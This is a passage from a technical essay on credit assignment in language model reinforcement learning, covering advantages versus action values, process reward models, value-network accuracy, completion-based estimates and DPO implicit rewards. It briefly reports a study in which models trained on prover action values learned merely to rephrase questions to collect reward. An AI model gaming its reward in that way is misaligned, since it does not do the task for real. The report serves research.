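$$J_{A^{\mu}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

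The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best policy stays the same even if $\mu$ is hopeless at the task.

Action values have no such guarantee, as the joke with the five-token setups showed. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, an agent chooses B or C, then makes a second choice. The second choice earns 1 or 0 after B, and 2/3 or 1/2 after C. The finisher $\mu$ starts with B and always makes the worse second choice.

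| Path | True reward | Total of the action values | Total of the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then the better choice | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C, then the better choice | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Both kinds of reward initially favor C because the finisher would not make the better choice after B. The advantages make up for this at the next step, where that choice earns a full point because the finisher would not have made it. The action values never do, so an agent that maximizes them chooses C and gets 2/3 instead of 1.

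Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure in practice. When they trained models on the action values of strong provers, the models learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after any rephrasing, so each rephrasing earned a high reward.

The advantages can make up for a bad start only if training counts the later ones too. From step $t$ to the end of a response, they add up to

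$$\sum_{k \ge t} A^{\mu}(s_k, a_k) = R - V^{\mu}(s_t),$$

where $R$ is the final score. The last term depends only on the prefix, so it has no effect on the average update. If a step's weight includes all later advantages, the choice of finisher therefore makes no difference on average, and every finisher works as well as the final score alone. In the weight used by Setlur and colleagues, a step gets only its own advantage under the prover. This is why their choice of prover matters, and also why the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

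Even where the theorem applies, it assumes accurate advantages. When the advantages are estimated, the bound gets worse as responses get longer and as the policy moves to prefixes where nobody checked the estimates.

### Step labels made from completions

Many process reward models learn from labels that depend on which model finishes the solution, although users may read the scores as grades for correctness. At first, developers paid people to mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, which is expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced these people with a language model, the completer, and defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The completer finishes the solution eight times from each step, and a program compares the final answers with the known one.

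The soft label for a step is the share of completions that reach the right answer, which estimates the value of the prefix for the completer. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is right and 0 otherwise. With eight completions that each succeed with probability $p$, the hard label is 1 with probability $1 - (1-p)^8$, so it in effect estimates the prefix's value for a completer that gets eight tries and needs only one to succeed.

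Neither label shows whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution contains an arithmetic error that the completer corrects 30 percent of the time. With eight completions, the wrong step gets a hard label of "good" with probability $1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$. If the completer solves the rest of the problem only 5 percent of the time after a correct step, that step gets a hard label of "bad" with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. Sampling more completions makes the soft label more precise, but it still measures the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from that step.

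*Math-Shepherd* used a model with 7 billion parameters as the completer, but some of the solutions its process reward model ranked came from a model with 67 billion. The labels still helped when the reward model chose among 256 solutions by the larger model to each competition-style problem. It picked a correct one 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent for a reward model trained only on final answers and 45.4 percent for taking the most common answer.

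### Labels compared with judgments of correctness

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), on Alibaba's Qwen team, tested how much the source of the labels matters. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they trained process reward models on labels from completions, from a large language model asked to check each step, and from people, then tested the models on two tasks. In ProcessBench, a model has to find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. In the best-of-eight test, the model picks one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counts.

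| Source of the labels | Labeled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were best for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset, and worst for picking answers. But the differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, higher than any of the three.

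Some solutions in ProcessBench contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a base model on the *Math-Shepherd* labels and another on the human labels, then tested both on these solutions. The first found 3.8 percent of the errors and the second found 38.2 percent. We would expect this gap if completions often recover from mistakes.

Models trained on completion labels can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct solutions. On the hardest set of problems, the model trained on the Qwen team's own completion labels marked errors in 46 percent of the fully correct solutions, compared with 14 percent for the model trained on human labels. This fits the idea that completers often fail after correct steps on hard problems. But the model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels accepted 95 percent of the correct solutions in that set and caught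 only 4 percent of the errors, so completion labels don't always err in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on completions produces a value model, which predicts eventual success, but they want a model that judges whether the current step is correct. If they are right, the low ProcessBench score is a failure only when the goal is to judge correctness.

The two kinds of score also have to be combined differently. Multiplying the step scores makes sense if each is the chance that the step is correct. But a good solution to a hard problem might have values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 after its three steps. Their product is 0.12, although the last value means that the solution succeeded. In the best-of-eight test, the models trained on completions did much better when Zhang and colleagues used only the last score, while the models trained on the other labels did better with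 the product or the minimum.

To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which the completions and the language model judge agreed on where the error was. About 40 percent of the data remained, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A larger version of the method produced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 in the best-of-eight test. They also found that completion labels worked best when a step counted as good if at least one of its eight completions succeeded. A stricter threshold labels more correct steps as wrong because it requires the completer to succeed more often.

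Later work still uses completions but tries to get better labels or judges from them. *SCAN* (2025) treats the labels as noisy and tries to clean them, while *StepWiser* (2025) uses labels from completions to train a judge that reasons about a step before grading it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still says the central challenge is to get reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation, and notes that completion-based estimates depend on the final answer.

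Being good at finding errors doesn't make a model good at predicting success, either. *Know What You Don't Know* found that a Qwen process reward model was poorly calibrated when predicting whether a solution would succeed. After fine-tuning on actual success rates, the Qwen model predicted success better than the *Math-Shepherd* model did.

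## How accurately can the value of a prefix be estimated?

Every split based on win probability needs a value for each prefix, which nobody can observe directly. A finished response wins or loses, as a sports team does, so the probabilities have to be estimated from many results. Sports analysts find this difficult even though they have far more results than most people who train language models.

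### Many plays, one result

Football analysts fit win probability models to about 230,000 first-down plays from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one label, the final result. Brill and colleagues measured how much this matters in random walk football, where they could compute the true probabilities. They simulated 4,101 games of 56 plays each and fitted the type of machine learning model that analysts use for real football. It was as accurate as a model fitted to about 128,000 plays that each came from a different game, which is 56 percent as many plays. That percentage was 31 with half as many games and 84 with twice as many.

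The loss is much smaller than it could have been with 56 plays sharing each result, because a game passes through any exact combination of time, position and score at most once. The results for one situation therefore all come from different games. The dependence reduces accuracy when the model estimates rare situations from similar ones, because those often come from the same games and so share the same results.

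The uncertainty in the estimates is also easy to understate. The bootstrap, a common way to measure it, refits the model many times to resampled plays and reports the range of the middle 90 percent of the answers. These ranges should contain the true win probability about 90 percent of the time, but they contained it only 60 percent of the time. Resampling whole games, and then plays within them, raised this to 76 percent. Brill and colleagues reached 90 percent only by resampling 35 percent as many games, which produced ranges averaging 6.3 percentage points wide. Analysts of real football can't tune their ranges this way because they don't know the true probabilities.

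For comparison, gaining one yardline on the opening play of this game is worth 5.3 points. The uncertainty about a value is about as large as the credit for a play, although some of the error cancels when neighboring values share it. The model's bias was worst early in the game, when big leads are rare and much of the game is still to be played.

Value models for text usually learn by some version of the same method. In the simplest version, which *Le Critique* (2026) describes, the model learns to predict a response's final reward from each of its prefixes. A response of 1,000 tokens then supplies 1,000 training examples, all labeled with the same reward. That reward is correct on average as an estimate of a prefix's value, but it is very noisy.

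Football situations are also easier to value because many games pass through the same one, such as a tied score at midfield with ten plays left. In text, hardly any prefix longer than a few tokens occurs in more than one response. A value model gets at most one verdict for most prefixes, so its predictions about them rely almost entirely on other texts.

### What value networks learn

The value network in PPO is typically a copy of the starting language model, with an output layer that returns one number instead of token probabilities. The policy writes a batch of responses and a grader scores them. The network then predicts the score from every prefix, and training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the actual scores. Training also updates the policy, so the network is always learning the values of a policy that is about to change.

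Kazemnejad and colleagues checked these predictions with DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. They sampled 256 completions after each step of a solution and treated the success rate as the true value. The network's accuracy improved during training, but even then only 65 percent of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. It often gave high values to prefixes from which the model almost never succeeded. In a second test, the network had to identify the best of five next steps. For most of training, it did about as well as random guessing, which would be right 20 percent of the time.

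The networks looked well trained by a standard measure, though, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variance in their targets across tasks. Prefixes probably differ in value mainly because some problems are easier than others, so a network can explain most of the variance by recognizing easy problems. But credit depends on the much smaller differences between neighboring prefixes of the same response.

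Further evidence for this explanation comes from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, who tested value estimates on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems. On problems it hadn't seen, PPO's value network had an average error of 0.161. Giving every prefix the average score of 40 responses to the same problem produced an error of 0.164. Training the network on the test problems themselves reduced its error only to 0.152. Its predictions stayed close to the problem's average score throughout a response, so it provided little more information about individual tokens than GRPO does. (The reference values came from 20 completions each, so even perfect predictions could show an error of up to about 0.09. This affects both methods.)

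Numca, one of their remedies, creates repeated situations like those in football by treating two unfinished responses as equivalent if they contain the same numbers so far. It then averages the final scores of all equivalent responses. This reduced the error to 0.136 on the mathematics problems. On science questions, where matching numbers are rare, its error was 0.217, compared with 0.215 for the plain average.

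Larger value networks may not give more accurate estimates. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model. The errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between runs that differed only in their random seed. Shan and colleagues argue that some value functions require more sequential computation than a single pass through a network can perform. They instead used a language model that writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. This model was more accurate and improved with size, but a rating in tenths is too coarse to show the effect of a step that changes the chance of success by 0.02.

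They also found that GPT-5 predicted success poorly unless it had enough information about the model solving the problem. We should expect this if a prefix's value depends on which model finishes it.

How much these errors matter depends on how training uses the values. If a token's weight is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, where $\hat V$ is the network's estimate, the estimate depends only on the prefix, so by the baseline identity even a very bad estimate leaves the average update unchanged and only adds noise. If the weight is $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$, then $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ also depends on the token, and its errors can push the update in the wrong direction. For this reason, *Le Critique* recommends against lowering PPO's $\lambda$ for language models, which would make the weights rely more on the network. A network may therefore be adequate for training and still be useless for finding out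 which token was responsible for the score.

### Estimating values from completions

VinePPO, proposed by Kazemnejad and colleagues, estimates value without a value network. The current policy completes the solution nine times from each step, and the share of correct answers is the estimated value of the prefix up to that point. Every token in a step gets the step's credit. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, even with one completion per step.

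Between 70 and 90 percent of the estimates from nine completions were within 0.05 of the estimates from 256 completions. Nine completions can't be that accurate when the true value is near 0.5, so the values of many prefixes must have been close to 0 or 1. The value network became less accurate as a solution progressed, perhaps because later steps resembled its training data less, while the estimates from completions became more accurate because the outcome was becoming more certain.

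They then trained DeepSeekMath and a smaller model, RhoMath, which has 1.1 billion parameters, on MATH and on the easier problems of GSM8K. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods that give every token in a response the same weight. The extra completions made each training iteration up to twice as slow for the larger model and five times as slow for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations and matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and a third of the time with the smaller one. It also needed no value network, which takes up 112 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters.

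These results are for whole steps, and credit for single tokens is much harder to measure. If a prefix has value $V$, an estimate from $K$ independent completions has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. Near 0.5, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{K} + \frac{0.25}{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{K}},$$

which is about 0.18 for 16 completions. Few tokens can have credits that large. As Zhao and colleagues proved, the expected variances of the credits along a response add up to $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the value of the prompt, and this is never more than 0.25. Since credits average zero, their expected squares have the same sum. A credit of 0.18 has a square of about 0.03, so a response can contain only about eight such credits on average, however long it is.

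By the same limit, the typical (root mean square) credit in a response with $T$ pieces is at most $\sqrt{0.25/T}$. If the values are near 0.5, each prefix needs about $2T$ completions to keep the standard error of an estimated credit no larger than this.

| Pieces of the response | Typical credit of a piece, at most | Completions per prefix | Completions for the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
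| 10 steps | 0.16 | 20 | 200 |
| 500 tokens | 0.022 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 23,000 tokens | 0.003 | 46,000 | about 1 billion |

Even then, the noise in a credit would be as large as the credit itself. Values near 0 or 1 take fewer completions to estimate, but the credits there are usually smaller too.

Credit is easier to estimate for longer pieces of a response because most of the errors in the prefix values cancel. If the estimate for a prefix is too high, the last token of the prefix gets too much credit and the next token gets too little. When we add up the credits in a 50-token step, only the errors at its two ends remain. The step's credit is therefore about as noisy as a single token's, but usually larger.

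A judge that returns probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also reduces the noise. After the unusual setup, the joke from earlier wins 90 percent of the time with one ending and 30 percent with the other. If each completion gets a single yes-or-no verdict, the verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.49. If a reward model returns the 0.9 or 0.3 directly, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the estimate needs only about 40 percent as many completions for the same precision. But more completions can't correct the reward model's errors, because they only make the average of its scores more precise.

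Completions that a fixed policy samples separately from one prefix are independent draws from that prefix's chance of success, so the formula above holds. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, warns that extra completions soon stop helping, because completions from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is $\rho$, any number of them is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent ones, which is about two at the correlation of about 0.49 that Emadi measured on GSM8K. This is a good reason not to treat many responses to one problem as independent evidence about all problems, but the limit doesn't apply to estimating the value of one particular prefix.

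Estimates can also combine completions with a value network. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) compared estimates for 256 prefixes with the average scores of 16 full continuations. A value network's direct prediction for the prefix had an average error of 0.211. When the network scored each continuation after 10,000 further tokens, the average of those scores had an error of 0.065. Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because continuations that ended within 10,000 tokens contributed their actual scores to both averages. Still, this approach could greatly reduce the computation needed for rollouts of very long responses.

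### Spending the completions on one step

One can also choose a single prefix and compare its completions with one another, rather than estimate a value after every step. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) do this with Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. The model first writes four solutions to a problem, then looks for the first wrong step in a failed one. It writes four new continuations from just before the step it identifies. These four form a group for GRPO, but training applies the resulting weights only to the tokens after the restart.

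All four continuations share the tokens before the restart, so those tokens can't be why some succeed and others fail. The method therefore narrows down where the difference arose without estimating any small change in value. But all tokens within a continuation still get the same weight.

To see why it might matter which prefix the algorithm restarts from, suppose only a share $p$ of the prefixes a model reaches offer a choice that would clearly improve its chances. Samanta and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the algorithm, restarts with a perfect guide to these prefixes need only a fraction $p^2$ of the samples that random restarts need. If one prefix in ten offers such a choice, that is 100 times fewer samples.

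They trained two models, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B, on 400 olympiad problems. Each method had a budget of about eight responses per problem. SRPO had the best result on seven of ten tests with Qwen and on six of ten with OLMo. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs on some of these tests:

| Model and test | GRPO | Restarts at a random step | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad mathematics | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
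| Qwen, materials science | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, materials science | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| OLMo, physics | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

The gains were large in some subjects outside the training, but Qwen didn't improve on the olympiad problems themselves, where it scored 26.0 before training. With Qwen, random restarts also produced much of the gain in science, while with OLMo they did worse than GRPO. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points for Qwen's physics scores under SRPO. The evidence was clearer on a set of 383 programming problems, where SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than the other two methods.

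The model was only moderately good at finding its own errors. In the programming experiment, about half of its restarts came at or before the step where a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, located the failure. After these restarts, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent when the restart came too late. SRPO also needs answers that can be checked automatically, and Samanta and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks where they can't be, such as writing jokes.

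### Restarting from text

Both methods restart the model from a prefix, which is slightly inexact when the prefix goes back in as text. Matteson measured how this affects the credit given to tokens in GSM8K solutions, at points where the model's top two choices were close. In the main experiment, the model completed the solution four times with the token it had written and four times with the runner-up. The difference between the two success rates was the token's estimated credit.

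Matteson computed each estimate three times with the same random numbers. The first run resumed from the internal state the software saved while the model was writing. The second repeated the first, and the third fed the prefix back in as text. Matteson calls the difference between the first two runs the replica floor. It shows how much an estimate changes even without re-feeding the prefix.

Across six configurations of three models, the exact repeats differed on whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 9 to 23 percent of the cases that counted. Re-feeding the text raised this rate by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Rounding caused the differences, because a tiny change in a probability can make the model draw a different token, and the completion may then end differently. With batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level routines that avoid these rounding differences, all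 three runs gave identical estimates for all 395 tokens tested.

Batch-invariant kernels make an estimate reproducible but no more accurate, and a different set of random numbers would still produce a different estimate. With four completions on each side and success rates near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.35 whichever kernels the software uses. When rounding changes a completion, the result is in effect another random draw from almost the same distribution, so much of the disagreement comes from the small sample size.

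This noise has little effect on averages, because errors in both directions mostly cancel when someone averages over hundreds of tokens or trains on many responses. In the main experiment, re-feeding changed the estimates by −0.011 on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and complete reversals from positive to negative were rare.

A list of "critical tokens" has no such protection, because each token is selected by its own estimate. Matteson imitated published methods by selecting every token with an estimated credit of at least 0.5, positive or negative. In the main experiment, the lists from the first run and from re-feeding had an overlap of 0.68, the share of tokens on either list that were on both. Two exact runs had an overlap of 0.84. For one model, Phi-4-mini, the overlaps were only 0.34 and 0.63, respectively.

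Such a list can be unreliable when it is based on few completions. Suppose a token makes no difference, and the model succeeds half the time with either choice. With four completions for each choice, the two success rates will differ by at least 0.5 in 29 percent of cases by chance. With 16 for each choice, this happens in 0.7 percent of cases. Matteson's overlap after re-feeding likewise rose to 0.90 with 16 completions. Batch-invariant kernels would reproduce the list exactly, but they would not remove the tokens that are there by chance.

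Zhang recommends that studies of credit report a replica floor and say exactly what they restored. For agents, this includes the state of the outside world, because neither re-feeding the text nor resuming the model's internal state undoes a change to a file or website.

### When verdicts on whole responses are enough

Training may not need accurate credit for every step. In the theorem of Jia and colleagues, step rewards fitted only to the totals of complete runs can still predict how well a new policy will do. With $n$ runs of $H$ steps and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, the prediction is off, with probability $1-\delta$, by at most about

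$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often the new policy reaches a state and takes an action there and how often the old policy does. If $C$ stays the same, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the length of a run, and runs ten times as long need about 1,000 times as much. Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

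Their theorem applies to data that have already been collected. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that has to collect its own data, and constructs a problem that is easy with feedback on every step but fundamentally harder with feedback only on outcomes.

Emadi reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about early steps. The argument describes a solution by its meaning instead of its exact words, so that different wordings of the same content count as one state. Each later step blurs the difference between a good early step and a bad one, because both can lead to the same states. If at most a fraction $\eta < 1$ of the statistical difference survives each step, then telling a good step $t$ from a bad one with total error $\varepsilon$ takes at least

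$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

final results, where $\Delta^2$ measures how different the two cases are right after step $t$ and is small enough that the signal at the end is weak. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps that remain.

For example, suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each further step switches it from one to the other with probability 0.05. The solution succeeds if it is on track at the end. An error with $k$ steps left then lowers the chance of success by $0.9^k$. With 10 steps left, the difference is 0.35, and it takes about 16 results with the error and 16 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. With 20 steps left, this takes about 135 results of each kind, and with 50 steps left, about 75,000.

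The two theorems don't contradict each other because, as Emadi points out, they differ in what they assume about coverage. Jia and colleagues need $C$ to stay moderate, while Emadi argues that it grows exponentially in long chains of reasoning. At the token level, each state is the entire text so far, so small changes in token probabilities multiply. If a new policy makes every token of a 500-token response 5 percent more likely than the old policy did, the whole response becomes $1.05^{500}$, or about 40 billion, times more likely, and the first theorem guarantees nothing useful.

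But coverage can be good even when the signal decays. The example has only two states, and almost any policy visits both of them often. If someone records the state after each step, we can count how often solutions switch and calculate the chance of success backwards from the end, as Palmer did for baseball. Brill and colleagues point out that every play then counts as separate evidence, although the model needs stronger simplifying assumptions. Emadi's bound doesn't rule this out, since it applies to tests that use only the final results. States are hard to recognize in text, because a half-written proof has nothing like the score and inning on a scoreboard to show whether it is on track.

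Emadi, citing Kazemnejad and colleagues, also uses the bound to explain why value networks give nearly constant predictions for early steps. But Kazemnejad and colleagues measured larger errors for later steps, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

How much the decay matters depends on the kind of credit one wants. With 50 steps left, the early error in the example lowers the chance of success by only 0.005. An effect this small is hard to measure, and a learner that ignores it loses very little unless many such errors add up. The decay is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether the step was correct, because even a plain mistake barely changes the chance of success. But if a reader can tell after 25 more steps whether the solution is on track, about 390 such judgments of each kind are as informative as 75,000 final results.

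## Do the probabilities of a preference-trained model reveal token credit?

Estimating a single token's credit from completions can take thousands of samples. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on preferences, seems to provide the same information with little extra computation. Anyone with the models from before and after training can compare the probabilities they assign to a token. Under certain conditions, this comparison gives exactly how much the token changes the value of the prefix.

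### How DPO works

Preference training usually aims for a high score $r$ but penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it was before this training. The goal is to find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a known form:

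$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It takes the reference model's responses and makes those with high scores more probable. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But solving the equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

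and the last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. DPO therefore trains the language model directly on the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model, because the log-ratio of a whole response serves as its score. Researchers call this score an implicit reward.

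The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too. Each token contributes its log-ratio reward, $\beta \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$. Adding up to the implicit reward doesn't by itself make these terms meaningful, since credits based on comma counts can add up to it too. Rafailov and colleagues worked out what the terms measure when training has found the best policy.

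### Win probability added with a different average

Define the soft value of a prefix $s$ as

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

To find the best policy's probability for the next token $a$, we add up the probabilities of all responses that start with $s$ and then $a$, and divide by the total for all responses that start with $s$. The result is $\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(V(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$, or

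$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = V(s,a) - V(s).$$

So the log-ratio reward is a form of win probability added. It uses the reference model as the continuation policy and replaces the ordinary average with an exponential one, which gives high scores much more weight.

Suppose the scores of the four jokes are their win probabilities, the reference model chooses each part by a coin flip, and $\beta = 0.1$. After the unusual setup, the two possible scores are 0.9 and 0.3. The average of $e^{9}$ and $e^{3}$ is about 4,062, so the soft value is $0.1 \log 4{,}062 \approx 0.83$, well above the ordinary average of 0.6. The table shows how the best joke's credit depends on $\beta$:

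| $\beta$ | Value of the prompt | Value after the unusual setup | Credit for the setup | Credit for the matching ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (ordinary average) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Near zero (best completion) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that the soft value lies between the ordinary average and the best possible score. Developers choose $\beta$ to control how far the model drifts, but it also determines how credit is divided. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the setup and the ending get almost equal credit, whereas under ordinary averaging the ending gets three times as much as the setup.

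Log-ratio credit also has an upper limit. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token's credit can't exceed $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is 0.069 when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.5. The best policy chooses the unusual setup 98 percent of the time and then the matching ending 99.8 percent of the time, so both get close to the maximum credit. Credit has no lower limit, and a plain ending after the unusual setup gets −0.53.

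### Why the split is unique in theory

Comparisons of complete responses leave one free number for every unfinished prefix. DPO fixes that number because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. If we moved 0.05 of credit from each ending to the unusual setup, each ending's probability would shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.5}$, and the two would add up to only 0.61. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this constraint doesn't limit which Bradley-Terry preferences a model can represent, because any such preferences correspond to some set of log-ratio rewards.

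Because of this constraint, the credits average less than zero when weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The two setups, for example, get credits of 0.067 and −0.320. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the responses that people preferred. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses typical of it, and their average log-ratio then has to fall. A slightly negative credit therefore doesn't mean that a token is bad.

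In practice the uniqueness is fragile, because it requires the data to settle the score of every response the reference model could write. Suppose the data compare only the best joke with the plain one, often enough to show that their scores differ by 0.4. Two very different writers then minimize the loss equally well:

| | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the unusual setup | 98.2% | 50% |
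| Chance of a matching ending after it | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of a plain ending after a plain setup | 50% | 1.6% |
| Credit for the best joke's setup | 0.067 | 0 |
| Credit for the best joke's ending | 0 | 0.059 |

Each writer's probabilities add up to one and yield a single split, but one writer's split gives all the credit to the setup and the other's gives it all to the ending. Writer B also combines a plain setup with a matching ending in 49 percent of its jokes, even though that joke wins only 30 percent of the time, and nothing in the data lowers the joke's probability.

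Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so how credit is split among tokens depends heavily on how the network generalizes. Jia and colleagues improved the theoretical guarantee for DPO so that it depends on how well the data cover individual states rather than whole runs. The improvement can be exponential in general, but not when each step is a token, because each state is then the whole text so far.

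Training also stops before it reaches an optimum. If each pair of responses has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the size of the credits depends on when training ends. The ranking of tokens by credit changes too. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's log-ratio reward during training and found limited overlap between the top 20 percent of tokens at earlier checkpoints and at the end. Se-DPO also learns a separate weight for each token during training, and even when tokens were ranked by those weights, the early and final top 20 percent overlapped by only 33.6 percent.

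### Process rewards without step labels

Yuan and colleagues noticed that the derivation doesn't depend on DPO's particular loss. Any reward model that scores complete responses with a log-ratio also gives a score for every step. They call such a model an implicit process reward model. It can learn from single responses marked right or wrong, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classification.

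Yuan and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used them to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three models, including the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each solution by the lowest log-ratio reward among its steps. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions, the DPO version picked a correct solution 50.4 percent of the time and the cross-entropy version 48.4 percent. Their reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*, which labels steps by sampling completions, reached 47.8 percent and needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Further training on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels didn't improve the implicit model, though they caution that those labels are noisy.

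They also argue that the soft value should be more accurate than either kind of *Math-Shepherd* label, because it lies between an average that is too low and a maximum that is too high. That seems doubtful, because each of those quantities is the right value for a different way of finishing the response, so a number in between isn't necessarily more accurate.

With the $\beta$ of 0.05 they used, the soft value is also very close to the maximum. Suppose the model gives correct solutions a score of 2.94 and wrong ones −2.94, which correspond to 95 and 5 percent confidence that the answer is right. If the reference model succeeds half the time from some prefix, the soft value is 2.91. If a mistake then cuts its chance of success to 1 percent, the soft value is still 2.71, or 94 percent confidence. The mistake lowers the value by only 0.2, while right and wrong answers are 5.9 apart. So even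 in a perfectly trained model of this kind, the value would hardly change after an error unless recovery was nearly impossible.

The selection results don't show that the theoretical split is the right one, either. Yuan and colleagues found that they could leave out the reference model when scoring with no loss of accuracy, which they note is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every token the same probability. Such a model would finish every solution with gibberish, so the resulting credits mean something very different, yet they selected solutions just as well. The log-probabilities of the original Llama model, without any reward training, reached 45.8 percent.

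The trained models were also worse at solving problems themselves. Llama solved 45.2 percent of the test problems before training, but the DPO version solved 25.8 percent and the cross-entropy version 28.6 percent. Training must have moved probability from correct solutions to wrong ones, much as it could with Writer B. According to the theory, the trained model is the best policy for whatever reward its log-ratios represent. Since that policy gets more answers wrong than the original model, the reward can't be a good measure of correctness across all solutions, even if it ranks typical ones well.

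A model can nevertheless accurately judge answers it can't produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The paper's implicit reward model distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3 percent of the time but never generated a correct one. Ranking only requires correct answers to gain probability relative to wrong ones, and both can remain extremely unlikely.

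### Using the log-ratios in training

*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) introduced reinforced token optimization, which trains a model with DPO and then uses its log-ratios as token rewards for PPO. This gives PPO a reward at every token, even though people compared only whole responses.

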